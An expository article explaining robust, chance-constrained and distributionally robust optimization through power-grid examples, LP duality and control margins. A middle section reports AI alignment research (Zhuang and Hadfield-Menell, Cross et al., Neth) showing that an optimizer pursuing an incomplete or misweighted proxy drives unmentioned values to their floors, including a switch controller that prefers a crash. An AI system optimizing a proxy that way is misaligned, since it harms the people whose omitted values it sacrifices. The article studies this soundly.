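# Whether robust and distributionally robust optimization protect against events their models leave out

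## The question and the terms it needs

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best plan that meets a list of requirements. Railways use it to draw up timetables, investors to divide money among assets, and grid operators to decide which power stations run in which hour. Nearly all of these plans depend on figures that are unknown when the plan is made, such as tomorrow's demand for electricity. Robust optimization, chance constraints and distributionally robust optimization are three methods for planning with such figures. In each, the planner states what the plan must withstand, and software then looks for the best plan that does.

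If software plans a system to survive a specified range of problems, what happens when a different one occurs? Grid operators had to face this question most recently after continental Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, in a cascade of rising voltage and disconnecting generators. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the cascade as the first of its kind.

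Protection against the events in a model might extend to events it leaves out. For example, spare generating capacity bought in case a power station fails is also available on an unexpectedly cold evening. But optimization tends to remove any costly margin that the modeled events don't require, which could leave a carefully optimized system worse off than a less carefully optimized one when something outside the model happens.

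*Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a 1998 physics paper by Carlson and Doyle, builds a toy model of the second possibility. Trees fill a grid of 32 by 32 sites, sparks land on it with known probabilities, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A designer who knows the probabilities puts firebreaks close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. This produces a dense forest with small losses. If the sparks then fall evenly over the grid instead, the frequency of a fire rises in proportion to its size, because the designer left the largest stands undivided where sparks used to be rare. A single tree growing in a firebreak is also enough to let a fire through. Carlson and Doyle add that a designer can protect against such problems by accepting a lower yield, and they caution against reading the model as a description of any real system. The model shows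 that optimized protection can be brittle, but it doesn't establish how often it is.

### Plans, constraints and margins

A railway timetable illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a train takes 50 minutes on average between two towns, and a planner must choose *t*, the number of minutes the timetable allows. The objective is the quantity a planner tries to make as small or as large as possible. Here it is *t*, which the planner wants to keep small because passengers like short journeys. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy. The train must be able to keep to the timetable, so with a running time of 50 minutes the constraint is *t* ≥ 50. A plan is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, so 50, 55 and 90 minutes are feasible here, but 45 is not.

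A plan's margin, or slack, is the gap between what the plan uses and the limit at which something fails. If a timetable allows 55 minutes for a 50-minute run, the margin is five minutes, and a train that loses more than that arrives late.

The nominal plan is the one that is best if all data take their expected values, which here is *t* = 50. Under this plan the train is late on half of all days, because it takes more than 50 minutes that often. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that the mistake of planning on averages is jokingly called the "flaw of averages".

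To do better, the planner has to describe what might happen. The outcome space is the list of variables in the model and the values each can take. For the train, the only variable is the running time. An uncertainty set is the part of the outcome space that the plan must withstand, such as every running time from 48 to 57 minutes. The planner uses judgment to choose this set. Goerigk and Schöbel (2015), in *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, describe it as the scenarios that are "likely enough to be considered".

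Some planners prefer to work with probabilities. A probability distribution assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a running time of 49 minutes. Past records rarely determine the right distribution, so the planner can specify a family of distributions, called an ambiguity set. It might include every distribution with an average of 50 minutes and no run longer than 70. An ambiguity set therefore contains distributions of running times, while an uncertainty set contains the running times themselves. Both are built from the same outcome space. If the driver falls ill and the train never leaves, neither set can represent the event, however large the planner makes it.

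### How the three methods differ

Robust optimization requires the plan to satisfy its constraints for every outcome in an uncertainty set, however likely or unlikely each outcome is. A chance constraint is less strict. It must hold with at least a stated probability, say on 95 days in 100, so the planner needs a distribution or an estimate of one. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the plan whose expected result is best under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set.

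Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust optimization (DRO) problem, a 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They trace robust optimization to a 1973 proposal by Soyster. Chance constraints go back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021) give the example of an electricity company that wants to produce power as cheaply as it can while keeping the probability of a shortfall at peak demand below an acceptable level. They add that cautious planners usually tolerate a failure probability of 5% or less.

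Which method suits a problem depends a good deal on how serious a failure would be. Goerigk and Schöbel think it sensible to require a bridge to withstand every traffic load in the set. Applied to a timetable, the same requirement would mean that every train must arrive on time whatever happens, which would take buffer times so long that the timetable would be unusable.

*Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) presents stochastic optimization and robust optimization as special cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). If the ambiguity set contains only one distribution, DRO becomes ordinary stochastic optimization, which looks for the best average result under known probabilities. If the set contains every possible distribution over the listed outcomes, DRO becomes robust optimization, because the worst distribution puts all of its probability on the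 worst outcome. Even this most cautious version considers only the listed outcomes.

Specialists in robust optimization openly acknowledge the limits of its guarantee. In *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) take three founding assumptions from the standard textbook. The second is that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences of a decision "when, and only when" the actual data lie inside the chosen set. A robust plan that fails outside its set therefore hasn't violated its guarantee. The definition doesn't determine whether the plan does better or worse there than some other plan.

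### Four ways an event can be unmodeled

"Outside the model" covers several different situations, and a method that copes with one may be useless in another. An unmodeled contingency is an event that escapes the model in at least one of these ways:

- (a) A modeled quantity goes beyond its assumed range. The operator prepares for demand of up to 110 units and demand reaches 120.
- (b) Quantities assumed independent move together. The operator treats two power lines as failing separately, and one storm brings down both.
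- (c) A variable or failure mode is missing. The operator lists the power stations that might stop and has no entry for thousands of customers disconnecting at once.
- (d) The system responds differently from the model. The calculations count on a power station to hold the voltage down, and on the day it does not.

Range failures, kind (a), are the most familiar and in principle the easiest to repair, since the planner can widen the set and accept a more conservative plan.

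With joint movement, kind (b), each quantity may stay within its own range while the combination is one the planner ruled out. Planners often rule combinations out on purpose. Goerigk and Schöbel describe the influential approach of Bertsimas and Sim, who thought it unlikely that all the uncertain figures in a constraint would hit their worst values together, and therefore protected the plan only against a limited number doing so. Guarantees about probability can also assume independence. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys several guarantees that a plan robust over a given set will violate its constraint with at most a stated probability, and two of the best known require the uncertain quantities to vary independently. A common cause such as a storm or a market panic breaks that condition without pushing any single quantity past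 its limit.

Widening the set does not help with a missing variable, kind (c), because the set has no dimension for that variable. In July 2024, for example, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of voltage-sensitive customer load to drop off the grid simultaneously. According to NS Energy's summary of findings by the North American reliability body NERC, operators had not anticipated this, and planners had historically prepared for large losses of generation but not for losses of load on this scale. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* advises operators and planners to expect such losses from data centers and cryptocurrency mines, even during faults that protective equipment clears normally. It happened again on 22 July 2026, when a similar fault in the same part of Virginia's grid sent about 3,800 megawatts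 over to back-up power, the largest transfer that the regional operator PJM has experienced, as Wharton reported in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). By then it was no longer fully a missing variable, since anyone who had read about the 2024 event could have included it in a model.

A wrong response, kind (d), is in one way the worst kind, because the plan can pass every check even when the triggering event lies well inside the uncertainty set. The checks use the same faulty description of the system as the plan. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account of the blackout, contains an example. The operator always assumed in its daily calculations that generators obeyed the voltage-control rules, but it concluded that on 28 April some did not absorb the reactive power those rules required. The operator has an obvious interest in that conclusion.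 ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), produced by an independent panel, also found that some generators had diverged from the requirements, but it faulted the requirements too, for not specifying how quickly a conventional generator should react.

Some events fit more than one of the four categories. Customer load was already a variable in every grid model before 2024, so the data centers could also fit (d), as load that responded to a voltage dip in a way the models left out. It seems more useful to ask what the planner would have had to change: the size of the set for (a), its shape or the assumed dependence for (b), the list of variables and failures for (c), and the equations that relate causes to effects for (d).

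### The N-1 rule

Grid operators were protecting their plans against specified failures long before most of them had heard of uncertainty sets. Their basic tool is the N-1 rule, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single listed component. N stands for the grid with everything in service, and "minus one" is the sudden loss of one transformer, line or generator. The operator keeps a list of such events, called contingencies, simulates each one, and checks that the remaining equipment would stay within its current and voltage limits. In robust optimization terms, this list is a finite uncertainty set.

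The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes the rule law and sorts contingencies into three classes. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection, roughly one line or one generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is several simultaneous losses without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the "reference incident", the biggest sudden imbalance that operators size their fastest reserves to absorb. Operators must list ordinary contingencies, along with exceptional ones that would have a high impact or that the weather has made much more likely. They do not have to list out-of-range contingencies.

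So European law already names much of kinds (a) and (b), and it deals with part of (b) by adding storms to the list as they approach. But the classes are based on how many components fail, so a generator that stays connected but behaves differently from its simulation doesn't fit naturally into any of them.

### Two buffers

A small invented example can be used to compare the methods. A grid operator holds two buffers, generating reserve and voltage-control headroom. Generating reserve is spare capacity that can replace power lost elsewhere. Voltage-control headroom is the unused ability of equipment to push voltage back toward its proper level by supplying or absorbing reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current system and sustains voltage without doing useful work. The operator holds *r* units of reserve and *v* units of headroom. Each unit of either costs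 1, so the total cost is *r* + *v*.

Two things can go wrong. A loss of generation of size *g* uses up *g* units of reserve, and a voltage disturbance of size *h* uses up *h* units of headroom. The system survives if *g* is no larger than *r* and *h* is no larger than *v*. The operator has always kept 5 units of each out of habit, at a total cost of 10. No rule requires this, and nobody has written down the reason for it.

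All four kinds of unmodeled contingency fit into the example. The loss *g* may exceed the largest value the operator planned for. Two power stations the operator expected to fail separately may fail together, so that *g* is the sum of both losses. The model may leave out *h*. Finally, a unit of headroom may deliver less than a unit of relief.

In this example, reserve and headroom cannot substitute for each other. The Iberian blackout gives some support for treating them separately. According to ENTSO-E, automatic load shedding, an emergency defence that cuts off customers, activated but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Real grids separate the two less cleanly than the example does, because one power station often provides both services. Red Eléctrica mentions plants that it had scheduled partly for voltage control and that also met demand. When buffers overlap like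 this, money spent protecting against one problem gives some protection against another, and the example leaves out this form of spillover.

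## Why an optimizer uses up margins that nothing protects

Suppose the operator in the two-buffer example, who keeps 5 units of reserve and 5 of headroom out of habit, uses optimization software with the sole instruction to minimize *r* + *v*. The solution is *r* = 0 and *v* = 0, which leaves the grid to fail at the first loss of generation or voltage disturbance. This is the correct solution to the problem as the operator wrote it, since the problem includes neither losses nor disturbances.

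According to the margin argument, the same thing happens whenever three conditions hold:

1. The margin costs something that the objective counts.
2. Nothing in the objective rewards the margin, and no constraint requires it.
3. The optimizer can reach a plan that lacks the margin and is otherwise just as good.

The chosen plan therefore lacks the margin. If the plan still had it, removing the margin would give a cheaper plan that meets every constraint, so the chosen plan would not have been the best one. This reasoning is hard to dispute, but whether a real problem meets its conditions is often debatable.

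A rule that protects one margin doesn't protect the others. If a regulator worried about power stations failing adds the rule "reserve at least 8", the cheapest plan becomes *r* = 8 and *v* = 0, at a cost of 8. This plan costs 2 units less than the old habit and survives larger losses of generation (up to 8 instead of 5). But it can't absorb any voltage disturbance, while the old plan could absorb one of up to 5. The 8 units of reserve are still a real margin against failure because the rule requires them, but the optimizer removes any reserve above 8.

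### Corners and prices

The two-buffer problem is a linear program because its objective and constraints are all linear functions of the decisions. With the reserve rule in force, the feasible plans are those with *r* ≥ 8 and *v* ≥ 0. The only corner of this region is at *r* = 8 and *v* = 0. From any other point, the operator can cut costs by reducing *r* toward 8 or *v* toward 0.

Larger linear programs behave the same way. If a best plan exists and the feasible set has a corner, at least one corner is a best plan. In a problem with *n* decisions, at least *n* constraints hold with equality at every corner. A scheduling problem with 10,000 decisions therefore has a best plan that is at 10,000 or more of its limits. Many of those limits are harmless, such as the rule that a power station's output can't be negative, but some may be limits at which equipment fails.

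The complementary slackness theorem identifies which limits the plan will meet exactly. Each constraint has a multiplier, which is roughly the amount by which the lowest achievable cost rises when the constraint tightens by one unit. Raising the reserve rule from 8 to 9 raises the cost from 8 to 9, so that rule's multiplier is 1. At an optimum, each constraint's multiplier times its slack is zero, so a constraint with a positive multiplier has no slack.

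The derivation is short. Write the problem as minimizing *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, where *x* lists the decisions and *c* their costs. Let *y* be a list of prices, none of them negative, with *A*ᵀ*y* ≤ *c*. Then for any feasible plan

*c*·*x* ≥ *y*·*Ax* ≥ *y*·*b*.

The two ends of this chain are equal for the best plan and the best prices, by the strong duality theorem of linear programming. The middle term therefore also equals them, so *y*·(*Ax* − *b*) = 0. The left side is a sum of prices times slacks, and no term is negative, so every term is zero.

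The converse can fail, because a constraint may have both no slack and a price of zero. Suppose a power station that has to run anyway supplies up to 3 units of headroom for free, and no more is available. Every plan with *r* = 8 and *v* between 0 and 3 now costs 8, so all of them are optimal. The constraint *v* ≥ 0 has a price of zero, so complementary slackness allows any *v* in that range, including 0, where the constraint has no slack. The operator's plan then depends on the solver. One that moves from corner to corner returns either 0 or 3, while an interior-point solver, which moves through the middle of the feasible set, ends near 1.5. Optimization can leave free margins in place, but relying on them would be unwise.

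### What happens to things the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described the same danger informally in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an online discussion of Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*. He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the two-buffer example, the neglected variable is headroom, and its extreme value is zero. Russell's "often" is a sensible qualification, since an optimizer need not move a variable if moving it wouldn't improve the objective.

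*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a version of this claim. In its model, the world has several attributes that people value, each with a lower bound. Utility, a measure of how good the world is, rises with each attribute. Cost also rises with each attribute, and it must stay within a budget because resources are limited. The optimizer maximizes a proxy, a stand-in for utility that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest. Utility, cost and proxy are all continuous. Under these assumptions, if the optimizer pushes the proxy to its highest feasible value and the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

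Their proof is a more general form of the margin argument. Suppose an attribute that the proxy doesn't mention is still above its lower bound. Reducing it slightly frees some of the budget, which the optimizer can use to increase an attribute that the proxy does mention. The proxy rises, so the earlier state wasn't optimal. The proof relies mostly on the assumption that every attribute draws on the same budget, which rules out margins that use none of it.

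Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this first theorem unsurprising and point out that the resulting state may not be bad. Their second theorem, which is about harm, assumes that, for any chosen level of utility, moving far enough in any direction makes the state of the world either infeasible or worse than that level. (Formally, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set.) Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. They also show that the guarantee fails without the condition.

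Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose, for illustration, that each attribute starts at 5 and can't fall below 0, so utility starts at 20. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to 0, so utility falls to about 14.1. From a less favorable starting point, utility can rise for a while before it falls, as it does in the run they plot.

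In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth objects that the second theorem doesn't establish that utility falls in any particular case, because the attributes' lower bounds may be high enough to prevent it. In Neth's example, two attributes, *x* and *y*, can't be negative and must satisfy the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Optimizing the proxy leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, so utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both attributes started at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both started at 2. Neth also criticizes the compactness condition as too strong, since it excludes any measure of utility that has a worst possible value.

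Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its lower bound today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than today's. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

In the two-buffer example, moving from 5 units of each buffer to 8 units of reserve and no headroom is harmful only if the lost headroom mattered more than the additional reserve and the money saved. On a grid that never suffers voltage disturbances, the optimized plan would be better. We can use the margin argument to predict which margins will disappear, but we need separate evidence about disturbances to show that losing them does harm.

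Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider requiring the optimizer to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. With a suitable proxy, gains in the proxy are then also gains in utility. The operator would hold headroom at 5 and raise reserve to 8, for a total cost of 13. They acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a system from changing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

### When the objective mentions everything

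Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not be enough to fix the problem, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They extend the earlier model to a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate.

Suppose the operator has a fixed budget of 8 units to divide between the two buffers, reserve (*r*) and headroom (*v*), and the software maximizes 2*r* + *v*. The objective rewards headroom, yet the best plan is *r* = 8 and *v* = 0, because a unit of budget adds twice as much to the objective when it goes to reserve. So the margin argument also applies when the objective rewards the margin, if that reward is smaller than what the same budget would add elsewhere.

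The theorem of Cross and colleagues applies when the set of feasible combinations of attributes is bounded. It relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible combinations from which no attribute can rise without another falling. For any point on this frontier, however little people value it, some proxy that rewards every attribute reaches its maximum there. So there is a proxy whose optimization is guaranteed to leave human value at or below a given level exactly when the frontier contains a point that bad. In their restaurant example, an automated manager has an objective that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and for some such objectives the best plan is to maximize meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

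These results show that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say they have not shown them to be likely, and that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A planner who chooses the weights with any care may never come near the worst ones. Still, when the right weight for a margin is unknown, the theorem is a reason to prefer a constraint to a reward. The constraint *v* ≥ 5 keeps 5 units of headroom at any weight, as long as the budget covers them.

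In another of their models, a single wrong value is enough to make an optimizer fail. Two trains approach a junction, and an automated controller sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The controller assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0. If it maximizes its values, it chooses the crash every time, whereas a controller that picked settings at random would choose it a quarter of the time.

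### Choosing the best-looking option

Ordinary random errors, which nobody plants, have a milder version of the same effect. In *The optimizer's curse*, a paper on decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate, they should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate. This is true even if each estimate, taken alone, is unbiased.

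Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option expects to gain 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With 30 options the average disappointment is about 2, so searching more widely makes the problem worse.

The optimizer's curse weakens when one option really is better than the rest, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In a 2007 correction, they traced the original figures to a mistake in their simulation. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 in the original paper. When they are two standard deviations apart, people choose the right option 92% of the time but still overestimate its value by 0.21 on average.

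The same selection should affect margins. Suppose software compares many plans, and its estimate of the headroom each one needs is slightly too high or too low. The plans that look cheapest will tend to be those whose needs it has underestimated. The chosen plan then satisfies its headroom constraint according to the software but has less real headroom than the operator believes. Smith and Winkler's result is about estimates of value, so this is an inference, but it requires only that the errors differ between plans and that underestimates make a plan look cheaper. It extends the margin argument to cases where the operator did write down a constraint.

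Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, moving the noisiest estimates furthest toward that expectation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to value the chosen option accurately or to choose the right one. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examine a practical case, the matching of refugees to places. Planners use a model fitted to past data to predict how much a new policy will help, a method known to exaggerate the benefits.

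### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Control engineering supplies independent evidence. Twenty years before he co-developed the forest-fire model, John Doyle studied a standard design called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. A controller keeps a system near a desired state, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. The LQG design is optimal for a system with linear equations and random noise when the objective penalizes the squares of both the deviations and the control effort.

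A controller's gain margin is the amount by which the system's response to its commands can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. By 1978, engineers knew that a simpler optimal design, for systems whose full state the controller can measure exactly, has a large guaranteed margin. The system stays stable if the response is any amount stronger than the model assumes, or weaker by just under half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the LQG design, in which the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, has no guaranteed margin.

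Doyle proved this with one small example. Let *m* be the true strength of the response, where the model assumes *m* = 1. The system becomes unstable if *m* exceeds

1 + 1/(*df*), with *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ) and *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*).

Here σ is the intensity of the noise disturbing the system and *q* is the weight on deviations. If both are 60, then *d* and *f* are both 10, and a response just over 1% stronger than the model assumes is enough to destabilize the system. Increasing σ and *q* can make the margin arbitrarily small. Of the four kinds of unmodeled contingency, this is kind (d), a system that responds differently from its model.

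The example shows that an LQG controller can be fragile, but not that every one is. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each controller. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the estimator, which gives up some of its optimality to improve the margins. In Doyle's own system, if the designer assumes extremely strong noise that enters along with the control commands, the controller regains nearly all of the margin it would have with perfect measurements.

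### When the conditions don't hold

The simpler controller also shows that optimization doesn't always use up margins. Its design is optimal and has a large gain margin, although no constraint requires one. The feedback that optimizes the controller's objective also produces the margin, so removing the margin would make the controller perform worse on that objective. The margin argument covers only margins that worsen the objective, so it doesn't apply here. Something similar can happen on a grid if the cheapest source of reserve is a power station that also supplies headroom.

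Margins can also survive because the optimizer cannot reach a plan that would remove them. If the operator has to buy reserve in blocks of 5, a rule of "at least 8" leads to a purchase of 10, with 2 units to spare. Software for scheduling power stations has to make thousands of on-or-off decisions, and it usually stops once it has proved that a plan is within a small percentage of the lowest possible cost, so the plan may still contain some slack. This slack is accidental. It may be nowhere near the limit that matters, and a better solver will remove more of it.

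Deliberately stopping early is more promising. Neth suggests optimizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. But this works only if people can tell that things are getting worse, and Neth notes that the effects may be delayed. This is especially a problem with margins, because an operator who cuts headroom from 5 to 0 sees lower costs every day until the first voltage disturbance, when it is too late to stop.

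The argument fails most completely when the objective already includes the cost of failure. Suppose voltage disturbances are equally likely to take any size from 0 to 10, and each unit by which a disturbance exceeds the headroom does damage worth *K*. The expected shortfall is (10 − *v*)²/20, so the operator minimizes

*v* + *K*(10 − *v*)²/20.

For *K* of at least 1, the best choice is *v* = 10 − 10/*K*. If damage costs twice as much per unit as headroom, the optimizer keeps 5 units of headroom, the same amount the operator held out of habit. If damage costs ten times as much, it keeps 9. It needs no rule requiring headroom. Robust optimization instead protects through constraints that must hold across a whole set of outcomes.

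Either way, the quality of the margin depends on how well the model describes what can go wrong. If disturbances actually range up to 20 and damage costs twice as much as headroom, the same calculation calls for 10 units. An operator whose model includes disturbances only up to 10 will buy 5 units, which the software will report as optimal.

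## Robust optimization: its guarantee and its price

Robust optimization did not attract wide interest until more than two decades after Soyster's proposal. According to the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues, interest grew in the late 1990s, when faster algorithms became available and researchers including Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui developed the theory.

Part of the case for robust optimization came from an experiment by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000). *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* took 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems, and checked what happened to the optimal plans when the data were slightly wrong. The worst case was PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 decisions and 410 constraints.

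### A plan that a 0.1% error ruins

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009), the field's standard textbook, examines one PILOT4 constraint. It requires a weighted sum of decisions to be at least 23.387405, with weights such as 8.598819 and 84.644257. Numbers like these usually describe equipment or forecast demand, and nobody knows them to seven digits. The book assumes that each weight is accurate to within 0.1%, except for one that is exactly 1. Under the worst combination of errors, the sum falls short by 104.9, or about 450% of the required amount.

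Such a small error can do so much damage because the required amount is the difference between two much larger ones. In the optimal plan, one term adds about 104,958 and seven others subtract about 104,935, which leaves 23.4. Errors of 0.1% in those seven terms can therefore change the total by up to 105, and the plan has no slack in this constraint.

The worst combination of errors is unlikely, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of errors at random. Each error was independent and equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.1% of the stated weight. The plan broke the constraint in half of the draws and fell short by more than 150% of the required amount in 18% of all draws. The textbook gives a mean violation of 125%, which seems to cover only the draws that broke the constraint. The mean over all draws, counting the successful ones as zero, is about 62%.

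PILOT4 was an extreme case, but other problems were fragile too. With random errors of just 0.01%, the plans for 13 of the 90 problems violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski required the plans to withstand errors of 0.1%, the objective worsened by less than 1% in every problem.

### The robust counterpart

Ben-Tal and colleagues base the method on three assumptions. The planner fixes every decision before seeing the true data. As Gorissen and colleagues also note, the planner is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the uncertainty set. The plan must satisfy every constraint for all data in that set. The problem of finding the best plan under these assumptions is called the robust counterpart of the original problem. If costs are uncertain too, the planner minimizes a number *t* and adds the constraint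 that the cost can't exceed *t* for any data in the set.

A constraint holds for every outcome in a set exactly when it holds for the worst one, so the robust counterpart doesn't need a separate constraint for each of the infinitely many outcomes in a set such as "every loss from 0 to 8". Suppose the operator in the two-buffer example wants to withstand generation losses from 0 to 8 and voltage disturbances from 0 to 5. Requiring *r* ≥ *g* for every such loss *g* is the same as requiring *r* ≥ 8, and the disturbances likewise require *v* ≥ 5. The cheapest robust plan holds exactly these amounts, at a cost of 13. It keeps both buffers, but a generation loss of 8.1 would still bring the grid down.

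Most constraints contain several uncertain numbers. Consider

*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *b*,

where each coefficient *a*ⱼ has an expected value *ā*ⱼ and may differ from it by up to *d*ⱼ in either direction. Soyster's version protects against all the coefficients taking their worst values at once. Coefficient *j* can then raise the left side by *d*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|, so the constraint becomes

*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + *d*₁|*x*₁| + … + *d*ₙ|*x*ₙ| ≤ *b*.

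The terms with *d* add up to the margin that the plan must keep. Absolute values aren't linear, but the planner can replace each |*x*ⱼ| with a new variable *y*ⱼ and require −*y*ⱼ ≤ *x*ⱼ ≤ *y*ⱼ. Ordinary linear programming software can then solve the problem.

Robust optimization looks for the worst case in each constraint separately, which can protect a plan against combinations of outcomes that the planner excluded. A slightly modified example from Stanford's *Lecture 18* (2025) shows how. Suppose two wind farms together always produce 1 unit of power, but nobody knows how much will come from each. The planner must promise a fixed amount from each farm and can't promise more than that farm produces. Either farm might be idle, so the robust plan promises nothing from either. The planner could keep these promises even on a day when both farms were idle, although the uncertainty set excludes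 such a day. But the plan gives up the unit of power that the farms are certain to produce.

### Leaving out the unlikeliest combinations

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, consider Soyster's protection too conservative when errors are random, since many independent errors are very unlikely to take their most harmful values together. They propose a set shaped like an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, which leaves out the corners where everything goes wrong at once. For independent errors, the margin can then take the form

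Ω√(*d*₁²*x*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²*x*ₙ²),

where the planner chooses Ω, a safety parameter.

The square root makes the margin much smaller when there are many uncertain terms. Suppose a constraint has 200 of them, each able to raise the left side by 1 unit. Soyster's margin is 200, while the ellipsoidal margin is Ω√200, or about 14Ω. If the errors are independent and average zero, the probability of violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), so setting Ω to about 3.03 limits it to about 1% with a margin of about 43. *Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) reviews bounds of this type.

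Ben-Tal and Nemirovski compare the two sets on an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how much to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds strongly in one range of directions and as little as possible in another. Without amplification errors, the nominal design has a peak unwanted response of 0.018, against a wanted response of about 1. With random errors of 0.1%, the unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536 in 100 simulated antennas, so the design was useless. Soyster's protection gives an unwanted response of about 0.110 and the ellipsoid gives about 0.065. In this example, protection extended well beyond the errors of 0.1% for which the robust designs were built. With errors of 2%, the unwanted response rose to at most 0.115 with Soyster's protection and 0.071 with the ellipsoid.

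The square root makes the robust counterpart a conic quadratic program rather than a linear one, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. Software can solve conic quadratic programs efficiently, but they are less convenient than linear programs, particularly when the plan also includes many on-or-off decisions.

### A budget of uncertainty

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, reduced the protection while keeping the problem linear. The planner chooses a budget of uncertainty, Γ, and the plan must still work when any Γ of the coefficients take their worst values and the rest stay at their expected ones. The plan is the nominal one when Γ is 0 and Soyster's when Γ equals *n*, the number of uncertain coefficients. Γ need not be a whole number. If it is 2.5, two coefficients can take their worst values and a third can move halfway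 to its worst value.

To find the margin, imagine an opponent who sees the plan and spends the budget as harmfully as possible. Let *z*ⱼ be the fraction of its maximum error by which the opponent moves coefficient *j*. The opponent maximizes

*d*₁|*x*₁|*z*₁ + … + *d*ₙ|*x*ₙ|*z*ₙ, with *z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ ≤ Γ and every *z*ⱼ between 0 and 1.

If changes in three coefficients can cause damage of 5, 3 and 2, and Γ is 2, the opponent changes the first two and causes damage of 8. The planner can't calculate this in advance because the damages depend on the plan, which the software hasn't chosen yet. The robust constraint, if written directly, therefore contains a maximization inside a minimization, which standard solvers can't handle.

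Linear programming duality, which also gave the complementary slackness theorem, removes the inner problem. Put a price *p* on the budget and a price *q*ⱼ on each limit *z*ⱼ ≤ 1. None of the prices can be negative, and they must satisfy *p* + *q*ⱼ ≥ *d*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ| for every *j*. Then whatever the opponent does, the damage is at most

(*p* + *q*₁)*z*₁ + … + (*p* + *q*ₙ)*z*ₙ ≤ Γ*p* + *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ.

Strong duality guarantees that the lowest value of the right side equals the greatest damage the opponent can do. In the small example, *p* = 2 with *q* = (3, 1, 0) gives 2 × 2 + 4 = 8, which is exactly the damage found above. The robust constraint therefore becomes

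*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + Γ*p* + *q*₁ + … + *q*ₙ ≤ *b*.

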